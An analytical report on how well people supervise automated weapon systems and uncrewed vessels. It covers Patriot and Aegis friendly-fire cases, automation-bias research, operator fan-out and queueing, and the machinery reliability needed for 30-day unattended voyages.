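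The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and called the system a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. SpaceNews reports that the panel nevertheless thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The criticism about combining data is more useful than the one about the operators' role, because a greater role does little for operators who have no other data to check Patriot against.

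Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why it had never been robustly fixed.

### USS Gettysburg: a fighter mistaken for a missile

Early on 22 December 2024, jets from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman were returning over the Red Sea from an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The carrier's escort, USS Gettysburg, mistook one of them for an incoming missile and launched two missiles, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The ship destroyed one F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The pilot of one jet saw a missile rise as he descended towards the carrier, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). No one died or suffered a major injury.

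The Navy published its investigation a year later, together with reports on three other accidents from the same deployment. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page account of rapid missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it. Janes reports that the investigators cited a lack of integrated training.

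These accounts describe mistaken decisions by people, not an automatic launch. But like the Patriot crews, the sailors mistook a returning friendly jet for a missile. A jet landing on a carrier descends towards the carrier's escorts, so some of its movements can resemble an attack. The fleet also knew that its aircraft were returning, so the investigation concerns how the carrier group shared information as much as what happened on Gettysburg.

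### How the Army and Navy used similar technology

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot with Aegis to show that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. The two systems offer nearly the same choices. An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew activates in advance, for example to identify aircraft by speed and position.

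| Function | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Judges each radar track |
| Identify automatically | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Monitors the labels |
| Pick out threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | In the loop: orders each shot |
| Fire | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | On the loop: can stop the shot |

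The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Crew training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and crews remembered the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. One researcher they quote argued that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

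The Navy put more people between the radar and the missile than the Army did. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is running automatically. According to a 1991 training manual, the identification equipment might be faulty, and crews should assign as many air units as possible to a doubtful contact. Responsibility rested with the people on watch. On this account, the Navy's culture led the crew of Vincennes to overlook correct data, whereas Army crews accepted a wrong classification because of their own service's culture.

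### Does the comparison hold?

The evidence about how crews were taught to treat these systems is better for the Army than for the Navy. The Army's 2002 Patriot guidance predates the Patriot shootdowns, but the Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown. It may reflect lessons from that accident, so it cannot establish how the crew had learned to treat Aegis in 1988. The manual is also not consistently cautious. It tells sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and no correct reply comes, so a sailor following it could also have fired on the Tornado.

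The contrast between trusting people and trusting machines is also less clear on close reading. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but Fogarty's report describes a radar track and a transponder code that people still had to interpret. The F-14 label began with an equipment reading that the identification supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft. His colleagues then trusted his announcement much as the Patriot crews trusted their icons. In both accidents, an early label went uncorrected because nobody compared it with independent information.

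Differences in mission could explain much of the rest. A Patriot crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile, so an automatic default makes some sense for that job even if it is dangerous near friendly aircraft. Vincennes was patrolling a gulf with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, where having people identify aircraft had more obvious value. To separate the effects of culture and mission, a researcher would need data on Army and Navy crews facing similar threats and friendly traffic, which nobody has for the three accidents.

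The comparison also rests on too few events. When Kahn and colleagues published it in November 2024, it covered one Aegis shootdown and three Patriot incidents in one war. The following month, Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own side. That makes the Navy's approach look less distinctive, though it doesn't refute their argument that practice shapes supervision. Foreign cases add little to the comparison. *Meaning-less Human Control* also examines the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, but these involved other weapons, crews and command systems.

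*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Its cases include Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. Its clearest example is a Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when the computer had been running for so long that it tracked incoming missiles less precisely. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. Training operators to be more sceptical of the display would not have fixed that fault.

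This explanation also fits parts of the Vincennes case. Sailors had to move the identification equipment's range setting by hand, and the large screens omitted altitude. Better communication between users and designers might have changed this. ARI's stronger claim, that design largely fixes the conditions for meaningful oversight once a system is in service, goes too far, because the Army could have changed Patriot's default mode or the training without altering the software. Neither change, however, would have given crews better information from other sensors.

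CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report by the US Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, supports a more complicated explanation. In its preface, Paul Scharre attributes the Patriot accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The comparison with Aegis shows that two services can give similar equipment different defaults, staffing and training. It is much weaker evidence that those differences caused the accidents, or that either service's approach is safer overall.

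### When there is no time to ask

The case for automatic defence is strongest against missiles that arrive faster than a person can decide. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf partly on the grounds that Iran could launch a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a few minutes' notice and that its flight time was "a matter of seconds".

Radar waves travel nearly in straight lines, so a ship's radar can't detect a low missile until it comes over the horizon. If the antenna is *h* metres above the sea and the missile is *m* metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile at about 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in roughly 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in about 31.

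On Vincennes, the first missile launched 17 seconds after the key was turned and took another 21 seconds to reach the airliner. Against the faster missile in the example, the same launch sequence would leave 14 seconds to detect the threat, decide and hit it. Better-trained people could shorten the sequence, but several missiles arriving together would make the problem worse. People may be unable to approve each shot, but they can still usefully choose beforehand when to allow automatic fire.

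This argument would not have justified automatic fire at Flight 655, because Vincennes tracked it for seven minutes. It also does not remove the need to identify the target, because the time limit depends on the classification. Once a Patriot display or a ship's crew has labelled a friendly jet a missile, people feel they have to act as fast as a real missile would require, which leaves them no time to correct the label.

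Narrow firing rules can help prevent mistaken shootdowns. One identification rule active on Vincennes automatically labelled aircraft as assumed enemies only if they were above 55,000 feet and travelling at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner, at 13,500 feet and 383 knots, was far below both limits. But a rule that narrow would miss many anti-ship missiles. The slower missile in the example travels at about 583 knots, only a little faster than the 500 to 550 knots that US forces had seen Iranian F-14s reach during interceptions. Adding a very low altitude to the rule would exclude most aircraft, but not necessarily one landing on a carrier, so the fleet would also need to keep returning jets out of the area where automatic fire is allowed.

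Crews can also switch individual weapons between automatic and manual operation. When Vincennes engaged Flight 655, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in its automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. This hold protects friendly aircraft, but someone must release it before a missile arrives, so it works best if the ship has some warning of an attack. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, has separate provisions for some automatic defences.

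Not firing can also kill people. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. Suppose a missile hit would kill 40 sailors, and the approaching object is either a missile or a jet with two people aboard. If only lives count and a shot always works, firing saves more people on average when the chance of a missile exceeds 2 in 42, or about 5 percent. If the object is either a missile or an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold rises to 290 in 330, or about 88 percent.

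The case for automatic fire is weaker for an uncrewed vessel. If nobody is aboard and the vessel is protecting no one else, shooting down a crewed aircraft to save the vessel can kill people without saving anyone. A navy might still value the hull or its mission, but it can't justify automatic fire as a way to save sailors. The case is stronger if the uncrewed vessel is defending a crewed ship nearby.

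## How well can people supervise automated vessels, and how many at once?

In the accidents and shootdowns described so far, people worked close to the equipment, and most looked after one ship or one missile battery. An operator in a remote operations centre may be hundreds of miles from the vessel, and owners hope to have each operator supervise several. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, report that most centres still assign one operator to one vessel. They know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

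Whether one person can supervise several vessels at once depends on how reliably the operator notices that a vessel needs help, how long it takes to help, and how often several vessels need help at the same time.

### Why watching is hard

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Drawing on vigilance research, Bainbridge argued that even a motivated person can't pay steady attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. The machine usually fails in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than someone who steers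 every day, but probably has less.

Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If software picks a course using more information than an officer could process in the time available, the officer can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. The officer may not be able to tell whether an unexpected turn is a mistake or the right response to a fishing boat they haven't seen.

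The American engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. She has argued that as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it pay less attention and are less ready to take over. This can be sensible, since someone who checks an autopilot every few minutes for a year and never finds an error has good reason to check less often, but an error may still occur soon afterwards.

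Experiments have reproduced this. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simplified flight task in which they tracked a target and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines but missed some faults. People caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they detected the faults well in both conditions. This suggests that competing tasks are a large part of the problem, which is a concern for any plan to have one operator supervise six boats.

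In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed two forms of automation bias in another simulated flight task. Participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. The officers of Royal Majesty made the first kind of error when they took the absence of an alarm as good news, and the Patriot crews made the second when they accepted a false missile label.

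Monitoring is even harder from a distance. An officer on a bridge can feel the ship roll and hear the engines change. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous ships, Lynch notes that remote operators lose these physical cues and so depend more on the technology they are meant to oversee.

### What more automation gains and costs

In 2014 Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked the results the same way. They calculated how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

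| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it stopped working. Onnasch and her colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The evidence is strongest for routine performance. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and the one for situation awareness only just reached it.

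These correlations measure how consistently the results changed with automation, not how large the changes were. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 91 percent in one experiment would count the same as a rise from 50 to 91 percent in another, provided that both were statistically significant. A navy therefore can't use the correlation of −0.34 to estimate how many more collisions to expect.

The pattern was sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern still has a plausible explanation. Choosing each turn requires an officer to know where the other ships are, so an officer who only watches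 software choose can lose track of them without noticing.

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, another researcher in the field, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable and different in kind from simple ones. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the numbers to a ship, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the results, since experienced crews also lost track of what the automation was doing in the ship accidents.

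### One ferry or three

MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships, envisaged one operator supervising six vessels. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer took part in trials of its control centre, which were meant to find human-factors problems in the design and did not compare different numbers of ships. In a student thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 people monitored one, three or six vessels. Each group had four or five people, too few to establish how many vessels one person can supervise.

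The best evidence so far comes from *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study of 32 people at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Each person faced two emergencies. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the other, the operator had to detect it and take control unprompted. The researchers varied the operators' background (navigator or gamer), how long they had been monitoring (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time they had to respond (20 or 60 seconds) and whether they had a decision-support system. People did worse with three vessels, with less time and without the support system. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on performance, and neither navigators nor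 gamers did better overall.

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) give more detail in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. They also tested 16 navigators and 16 gamers in the NTNU laboratory, and varied almost the same factors. The two papers very probably describe the same participants, so their findings should not be treated as independent.

The simulated vessel was milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that crosses a canal about 100 metres wide. The ferry detected an approaching boat 40 metres away and slowed to a stop to let it pass. That put the ferry in the path of a second boat, which its software could not handle. The operator had to press a button to take control and then steer clear with a joystick. Only some operators received an on-screen warning. With 60 seconds available, every operator took control before a collision. With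 20 seconds, the proportions who did so were as follows.

| Vessels and traffic | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than 10 other boats | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, 15 other boats | 75% | 0% |

The striking result in the bottom right-hand cell doesn't show that nobody can supervise three ferries. If the 32 people were evenly spread over the eight combinations of time, warning and workload, each percentage describes only four people. The operators with three ferries also had heavier traffic to watch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of supervising more ferries from that of heavier traffic. An even spread would also give six late takeovers in all, which is hard to reconcile with the ten sessions that Cheng and colleagues elsewhere set aside because a collision happened before the operator took control.

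Taking control in time was not always enough. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if the ferry was still a safe distance from both boats, defined as the combined length of the two vessels. In a statistical model of the results, the chance of an adequate takeover was about 69 percent with 60 seconds and about 20 percent with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the ferry collided even though the operator had already taken over. A centre that records only how quickly its operators take over would miss these cases.

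### How long a takeover takes

The NTNU operators were already watching the right screens and never waited long for the next event. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on automated inland vessels suggesting that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The delay could be minutes long on a large ship, or if the operator is on call rather than at the console.

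Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), studied supervision through an existing situation at sea, in which a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge. The captain has to take over a ship he has not been monitoring, often knowing little about why he was called. The researchers surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom said they had answered emergency calls. On average, they estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do, and 6.1 minutes for routine calls. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

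The captains also described the most stressful call they could remember. On average, they had needed 3.1 minutes to take over and had 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late. The average margin was five minutes, but a captain who takes over slowly when little time is available could still be too late. The slowest emergency estimate in the survey was 10 minutes, longer than the average time available. Nine captains estimated 5 minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

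The captains gave these figures from memory, and only 37 answered every question. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which a console operator does not have to make. But a captain knows the ship and has an officer there to explain the problem, whereas an operator taking over an empty ship would have only the alarms and messages. Of the 37 captains, 27 said the officer's handover had been effective in their most stressful case, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages.

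### Fan-out and waiting

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively. Robotics researchers estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably with no help, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a boat can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While it runs alone, the operator has time to help five other boats for 4 minutes each, so one operator can supervise six boats in total (20/4 + 1 = 6).

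Six boats would keep the operator busy for all 24 minutes of every cycle, with no time to rest or think about which boat is likely to get into trouble next. The estimate also assumes that each boat needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Fan-out also depends on the boat's surroundings. In open ocean, the same boat might run safely for two hours without help, which gives a fan-out of 31. In a busy strait it might need help after 8 minutes, which gives 3. An operator with six boats spread between the two could quickly have too many if several entered the strait together.

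Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argued that the estimate must include the time vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has not yet noticed the request, or has not yet worked out what has changed. If each boat in the example waits 4 minutes, its request takes 8 minutes in all and the fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, or three whole boats.

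Counting the wait as work is reasonable when the operator spends it working out what has happened. It is only a rough penalty when the boat is waiting in a queue, because the operator is then helping another boat whose time the formula already includes. Cummings and Mitchell studied uncrewed aircraft and found that waits due to lost situation awareness alone cut predicted capacity by 36 percent, compared with a model without any waits. The system was highly automated and the operator mainly handled exceptions, so automation did not remove the problem.

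Waits build up well before an operator is fully occupied. Suppose the boats in the example ask for help at random, with the same average times of 20 and 4 minutes, and that both times vary widely, following exponential distributions. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 5.7 minutes with six boats and 1.5 minutes with three. With six boats the operator would still be idle for nearly a fifth of the time, so a manager who looked only at how busy the operator was might conclude that they could take on more.

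### When every boat calls at once

Averages are most misleading when one cause affects the whole fleet. If an enemy starts jamming satellite navigation and all six boats ask for help together, the operator reaches the last one 20 minutes later, after helping the other five for 4 minutes each. At 20 knots, that boat has travelled nearly 7 nautical miles. If the operator needs another 4 minutes to understand each boat's situation before acting, the last boat waits 40 minutes before the operator looks at it and travels more than 13 nautical miles. These figures assume the radio link still works. If jamming cuts that too, the operator may be unable to help any of the boats.

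Several boats rarely need help at the same time by chance, but jamming, fog, a software fault or dense traffic can affect every boat in an area at once. An owner deciding how many boats one person can supervise should therefore consider how long the last boat can safely wait for help on the worst day, rather than the average workload.

Extra operators shorten the waits, but a centre may need many of them. With two operators sharing the six boats, the last pair would wait 8 minutes. With three, half the boats would still wait 4 minutes, which may be too long if another ship is crossing ahead. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who help automated road vehicles past road works, includes a test in which several requests arrive at once. It cites earlier research estimating that when one of the *N* vehicles an operator supervises requires a takeover, the centre needs up to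 *N* − 1 additional operators.

The extra people could plan missions or maintain equipment nearby instead of watching boats all day, provided they can reach a console in time. But like the captains in the Polish survey, they would then be taking over a vessel they had not been following. In simulations of teams that control several robots, teams with spare capacity did better than those working at or near their limit, so a quiet shift in a control centre does not necessarily mean the centre is overstaffed.

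### Directing a swarm

People who expect one person to control dozens of vessels often point to swarms. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its OFFSET programme around infantry units using swarms of about 250 small air and ground robots. Nobody could supervise that many one at a time, because checking each robot for just four seconds would take nearly 17 minutes.

A swarm commander instead gives an order to a group, such as to search a building, and software divides the work among the robots. If 250 robots form ten groups, the commander has ten things to follow. If a robot crashes or gets lost, another can take its place, often without the commander doing anything. So the number of robots one person directs in such a trial is a different measure from fan-out, which counts vehicles that each get help when they need it.

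This approach could suit cheap boats searching an empty stretch of sea or attacking together. A small drone that goes astray in an empty training area, for example, may harm nobody. The approach is much less suitable for expensive vessels like the US Navy's medium USVs, or for any boat among merchant ships. A 40-metre vessel that goes astray in a shipping lane can kill the crew of a fishing boat, even if the rest of its group completes the search. A navy could still direct several such vessels as a group while they follow a route, but someone would have to be free to attend to each one that met traffic.

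### What might help

The most direct evidence is for alerts. In the NTNU experiment, when people watching three ferries had 20 seconds to take over, a warning raised the share who did so in time from none to three-quarters, though each group had perhaps four people. But a warning depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong, and Royal Majesty's alarm failed to do this. Alarms also don't always give people the information they need. In their most stressful cases, 11 of the 37 captains rated the bridge's alarms and messages as ineffective, while only one rated the human handover that way. An alert would be closer to what a good watch officer says if it included what the vessel has detected, what it is about to do and how long the operator has to respond.

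Christensen and colleagues are trying to extend alerts to hazards that ordinary navigation software does not recognise, such as a burning vessel or a flag that means divers are in the water. A fast program flags an unusual camera image, and a slower model that can interpret pictures chooses a cautious manoeuvre while the operator prepares to take over. They tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and one real vessel. They hope the system will help one person supervise several vessels, but they have not tested that.

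Displays can also show what the automation plans to do, which other options it evaluated and its estimated confidence. Across about 100 studies relevant to autonomous ships, such features tended to improve people's understanding and help them judge how far to trust the system, though its reliability and predictability often mattered more to their trust. Better understanding should also make takeovers faster, but there is less evidence for this. Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the effect of breakdowns in their 18 experiments, but these were too few to detect a moderate benefit, so they did not conclude that displays are useless. More information also takes longer to read, and an operator with six boats has to read it for each one.

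Bainbridge's half-hour limit is a reason to shorten watches, but the maritime evidence for doing so is weak. The NTNU team found only minor effects on performance after 30 minutes of monitoring compared with 5. This doesn't show that long watches are safe, since 30 minutes is an eighth of a traditional four-hour watch, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Shorter watches also mean more handovers, in which the new operator has to learn the state of every vessel from the beginning. Ten of the 37 captains considered the officer's handover less than fully effective in their most stressful case. A centre could reduce this risk by overlapping shifts or by changing operators one vessel at a time.

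Another approach is to adjust how much the automation does, so that people stay involved. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight experiment in which pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than when the whole targeting task was automated. Both automated conditions produced less tracking error than manual control. These results fit Onnasch's advice that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But she and her colleagues rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to improve routine performance and worsen performance after failures.

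In a fleet, involving the operator more closely also reduces the number of boats one person can supervise, an effect that experiments with a single machine do not show. Suppose the operator has to approve every significant turn, so the boat in the earlier example needs 4 minutes of attention after every 8 minutes alone instead of every 20. Its fan-out falls from 6 to 3. The operator would know more about each boat but could supervise only half as many. An owner can't promise both close involvement and many vessels per person without cutting the time each decision takes.

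Software could vary the operator's involvement automatically, for example by handing back tasks when the operator has little to do and taking them over when several boats need attention. This would help with uneven workload, but it could also cause mode confusion, in which the operator loses track of who or what is in control. The crew of the John S. McCain lost track of which station had the steering on a single ship. An operator supervising six boats that can each change modes automatically could make the same mistake with any of them. Letting only the operator change modes would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would add another task at the busiest moment.

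Practice with failures is probably easier to arrange than any of these changes. Earlier research by Dietrich Manzey, one of Onnasch's co-authors, and others found that experiencing automation failures in training affects how people later use the automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training. A remote operations centre could regularly simulate a false position, a missed contact or six simultaneous calls, and record how long the last boat waited. Unlike published experiments, these drills would give the centre figures for its own operators, screens and boats.

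## How long can a ship's machinery run with nobody aboard?

Engineers on many merchant ships already leave the engines running unattended overnight. They work in the engine room by day and make a last round in the evening, and an alarm wakes one of them if something goes wrong. The IMO recommended safeguards for this practice in 1971. They became compulsory for ships on international voyages in September 1984, under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. The rules are in part E of chapter II-1, on "periodically unattended machinery spaces".

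Regulation 46 sets the general standard. According to *Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* (2024), a ship with an unattended engine room must be as safe as one with engineers on watch there, in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring. The other regulations cover the equipment that makes this possible.

| Safeguard | What happens automatically | What a person still has to do |
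|---|---|---|
| Fire detection | An alarm sounds on the bridge and for an engineer | Find the fire and make sure it is out |
| Flood detection | Sensors low in the hull detect leaking water or oil | Find the leak and stop it |
| Bridge control | The officer on the bridge sets the engine's speed directly | Take over beside the engine if this control fails |
| Voice link | The bridge, control room and engineers' cabins stay connected | Answer the call |
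| Alarm system | It calls the duty engineer, then others if nobody responds | Diagnose and correct the fault |
| Automatic shutdown | A machine in immediate danger stops | Repair it and restart it |
| Standby machinery | A spare generator or pump starts when one fails | Repair the first, so that there is a spare again |

Every entry in the right-hand column depends on someone being able to reach the engine room. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) called for a fire alarm distinct from all others on the ship and audible to both the bridge and a responsible engineer officer. Under New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (NZ Gazette, 1989), an alarm continues until someone accepts it, and its warning light stays on until the fault is gone. On an uncrewed vessel, an operator ashore can accept the alarm, but the fault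 may remain, with the light on, for the rest of the voyage.

Part E sets no maximum number of hours. In the comments under Marine Insight's *What are the Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship*, one reader quotes a DNV rule that requires enough automation for 24 hours of unattended running, or for a shorter stated maximum, and another gives a limit of 16 hours. Neither comment is an official source, but both figures describe the time between an engineer's visits, which is far shorter than a month at sea.

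Automatic shutdown is the safeguard that changes most when nobody is aboard. On a crewed ship, stopping an overheating engine usually saves it for the engineers to repair. SOLAS restricts automatic shutdown of the main propulsion to cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion, because a ship without power is also in danger. On an uncrewed vessel, the engine may stay stopped until a tug arrives, so an owner might reasonably prefer to ruin the engine if running it for another hour would take the vessel clear of a shipping lane. The designer has to decide in advance whether the engine should shut down in such cases and what the vessel does once it has lost power.

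### How reliable the machines have to be

Engineers measure reliability by mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total running time divided by the number of failures. If failures happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance *P* that a machine runs for *t* hours without one is:

P = exp(−t / MTBF)

A 30-day voyage lasts 720 hours. A machine with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 720 hours has a 37 percent chance of completing the voyage without failing, since a few very long runs raise the average. For a 90 percent chance, the machine needs an MTBF of about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months of continuous running.

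A vessel also needs many machines to work at once. It might depend on an engine, a gearbox, a generator, a steering motor, a control computer, and pumps for fuel, oil and cooling water. If each of these eight has a 90 percent chance of lasting the month, the chance that all of them do is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require each machine to have an MTBF of about 55,000 hours, or more than six years.

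Carrying spare machines is a much cheaper way to keep a ship running unattended. If the vessel has two of each machine and needs only one, it loses a function only when both fail. If each machine has a 10 percent chance of failing during a voyage, both fail in 1 percent of voyages.

| Arrangement | MTBF of each machine | Chance of 720 hours with everything needed still working |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 6,800 hours | 90% |
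| Eight machines, all needed | 6,800 hours | 43% |
| Eight machines, all needed | 55,000 hours | 90% |
| Eight pairs, one of each pair needed | 6,800 hours | 92% |
| Eight pairs, with a 5% chance of bad fuel stopping everything | 6,800 hours | 88% |

Installing two of each ordinary machine therefore helps about as much as making each one eight times as reliable. This assumes that the vessel always detects a failure and switches correctly to the other machine, but the equipment that does this can also fail.

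A spare machine also gives less protection without an engineer aboard. If one of a pair fails halfway through the month, the other must run alone for the remaining 360 hours, with about a 5 percent chance of failing in that time. An engineer who repairs the first machine within 10 hours reduces that risk to about 0.15 percent.

The protection a ship gets from having several power units depends on how much power it needs. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core Sea* (2026) reports a plan to test four 200-kilowatt units on Defiant, an experimental uncrewed ship. If each unit had a 90 percent chance of lasting the voyage, the chance of keeping at least 600 kilowatts to the end would be about 95 percent. A ship that routinely needed all 800 kilowatts would have no spare unit, and its chance of keeping full power to the end would be 66 percent.

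Water or dirt in the fuel can stop both engines of a pair, and rough weather can stir up sediment in the tanks just when the vessel most needs power. If there is a 5 percent chance that the shared fuel stops both engines, as in the last row of the table, adding spare engines on the same fuel cannot raise the total above 95 percent.

A single cause can stop all of a ship's generators, even on a well-equipped ship with a crew. In March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all three of its working generators in a storm off Norway, with 1,373 people aboard. Norwegian investigators found that the engines' lubricating oil was too low for the heavy rolling and pitching, so the oil pressure dropped and the engines shut down. Separate oil tanks did not help because all of them were low. The crew restored power before the ship could run aground. Hyliion, the maker of Defiant's proposed units, says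 they can be spread around the ship, which would help against a fire or flood in one compartment but not against bad fuel.

The formula also leaves out wear. Filters clog and oil degrades, so the risk of failure rises during a long run without servicing. An MTBF from a crewed ship can mislead because engineers were maintaining the machines. An engine that needs an oil change every 500 hours may have an excellent record and still be unfit for a 720-hour voyage with nobody aboard. Designers can fit a bigger oil supply, or two filters with a valve that switches to the clean one, but they have to find a similar solution for every part that would otherwise need attention.

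### Software in place of an engineer

Software can take over some of an engineer's decisions about how to run the machinery. Rolls-Royce describes its Artificial Chief Engineer as a control system that monitors the health of a ship's engines, propulsion, electrical network and fuel system, and decides how to operate them to improve efficiency, reduce wear or suit the mission. A log of failures from long voyages would be better evidence than the developer's description.

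Good machinery-management software could slow an engine that was running hot, start a spare pump or close a valve on a leaking pipe. It could act faster than an operator ashore, and without a radio link. But it can't replace a cracked pipe, and it can close only motorized valves. If one program controls both machines in every pair, a fault in that program could also disable both. A database error stopped the propulsion on USS Yorktown in much this way.

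How long the machinery can run also depends on the quality of its sensors. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports on efforts at the IMO to reduce the number of alarms crews face and prioritize the dangerous ones. A crew can learn to ignore a faulty sensor, though they may then miss a real fault later, whereas software that relies on the same sensor may shut down a healthy engine.

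### The 720-hour test

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 barred the Navy from starting formal development of its large USVs until their engine systems had passed a 720-hour test. U.S. Navy (2023) reported the first pass, by a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar generator engine on land in Chesapeake, Virginia. After 100 hours of preliminary running, the engine ran for 30 days with no maintenance or human intervention. By December 2024, all six industry teams had passed with engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU, according to U.S. Navy (2024).

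The Navy concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance. The tests show that these engines can run that long, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they would. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free runs, one 720-hour run without failure shows with 95 percent confidence only that the mean time between failures is above about 240 hours. To show with the same confidence that a system has at least a 90 percent chance of completing the 30 days, a team would need 29 failure-free runs in a row. The six teams tested different equipment, so their results can't simply be combined.

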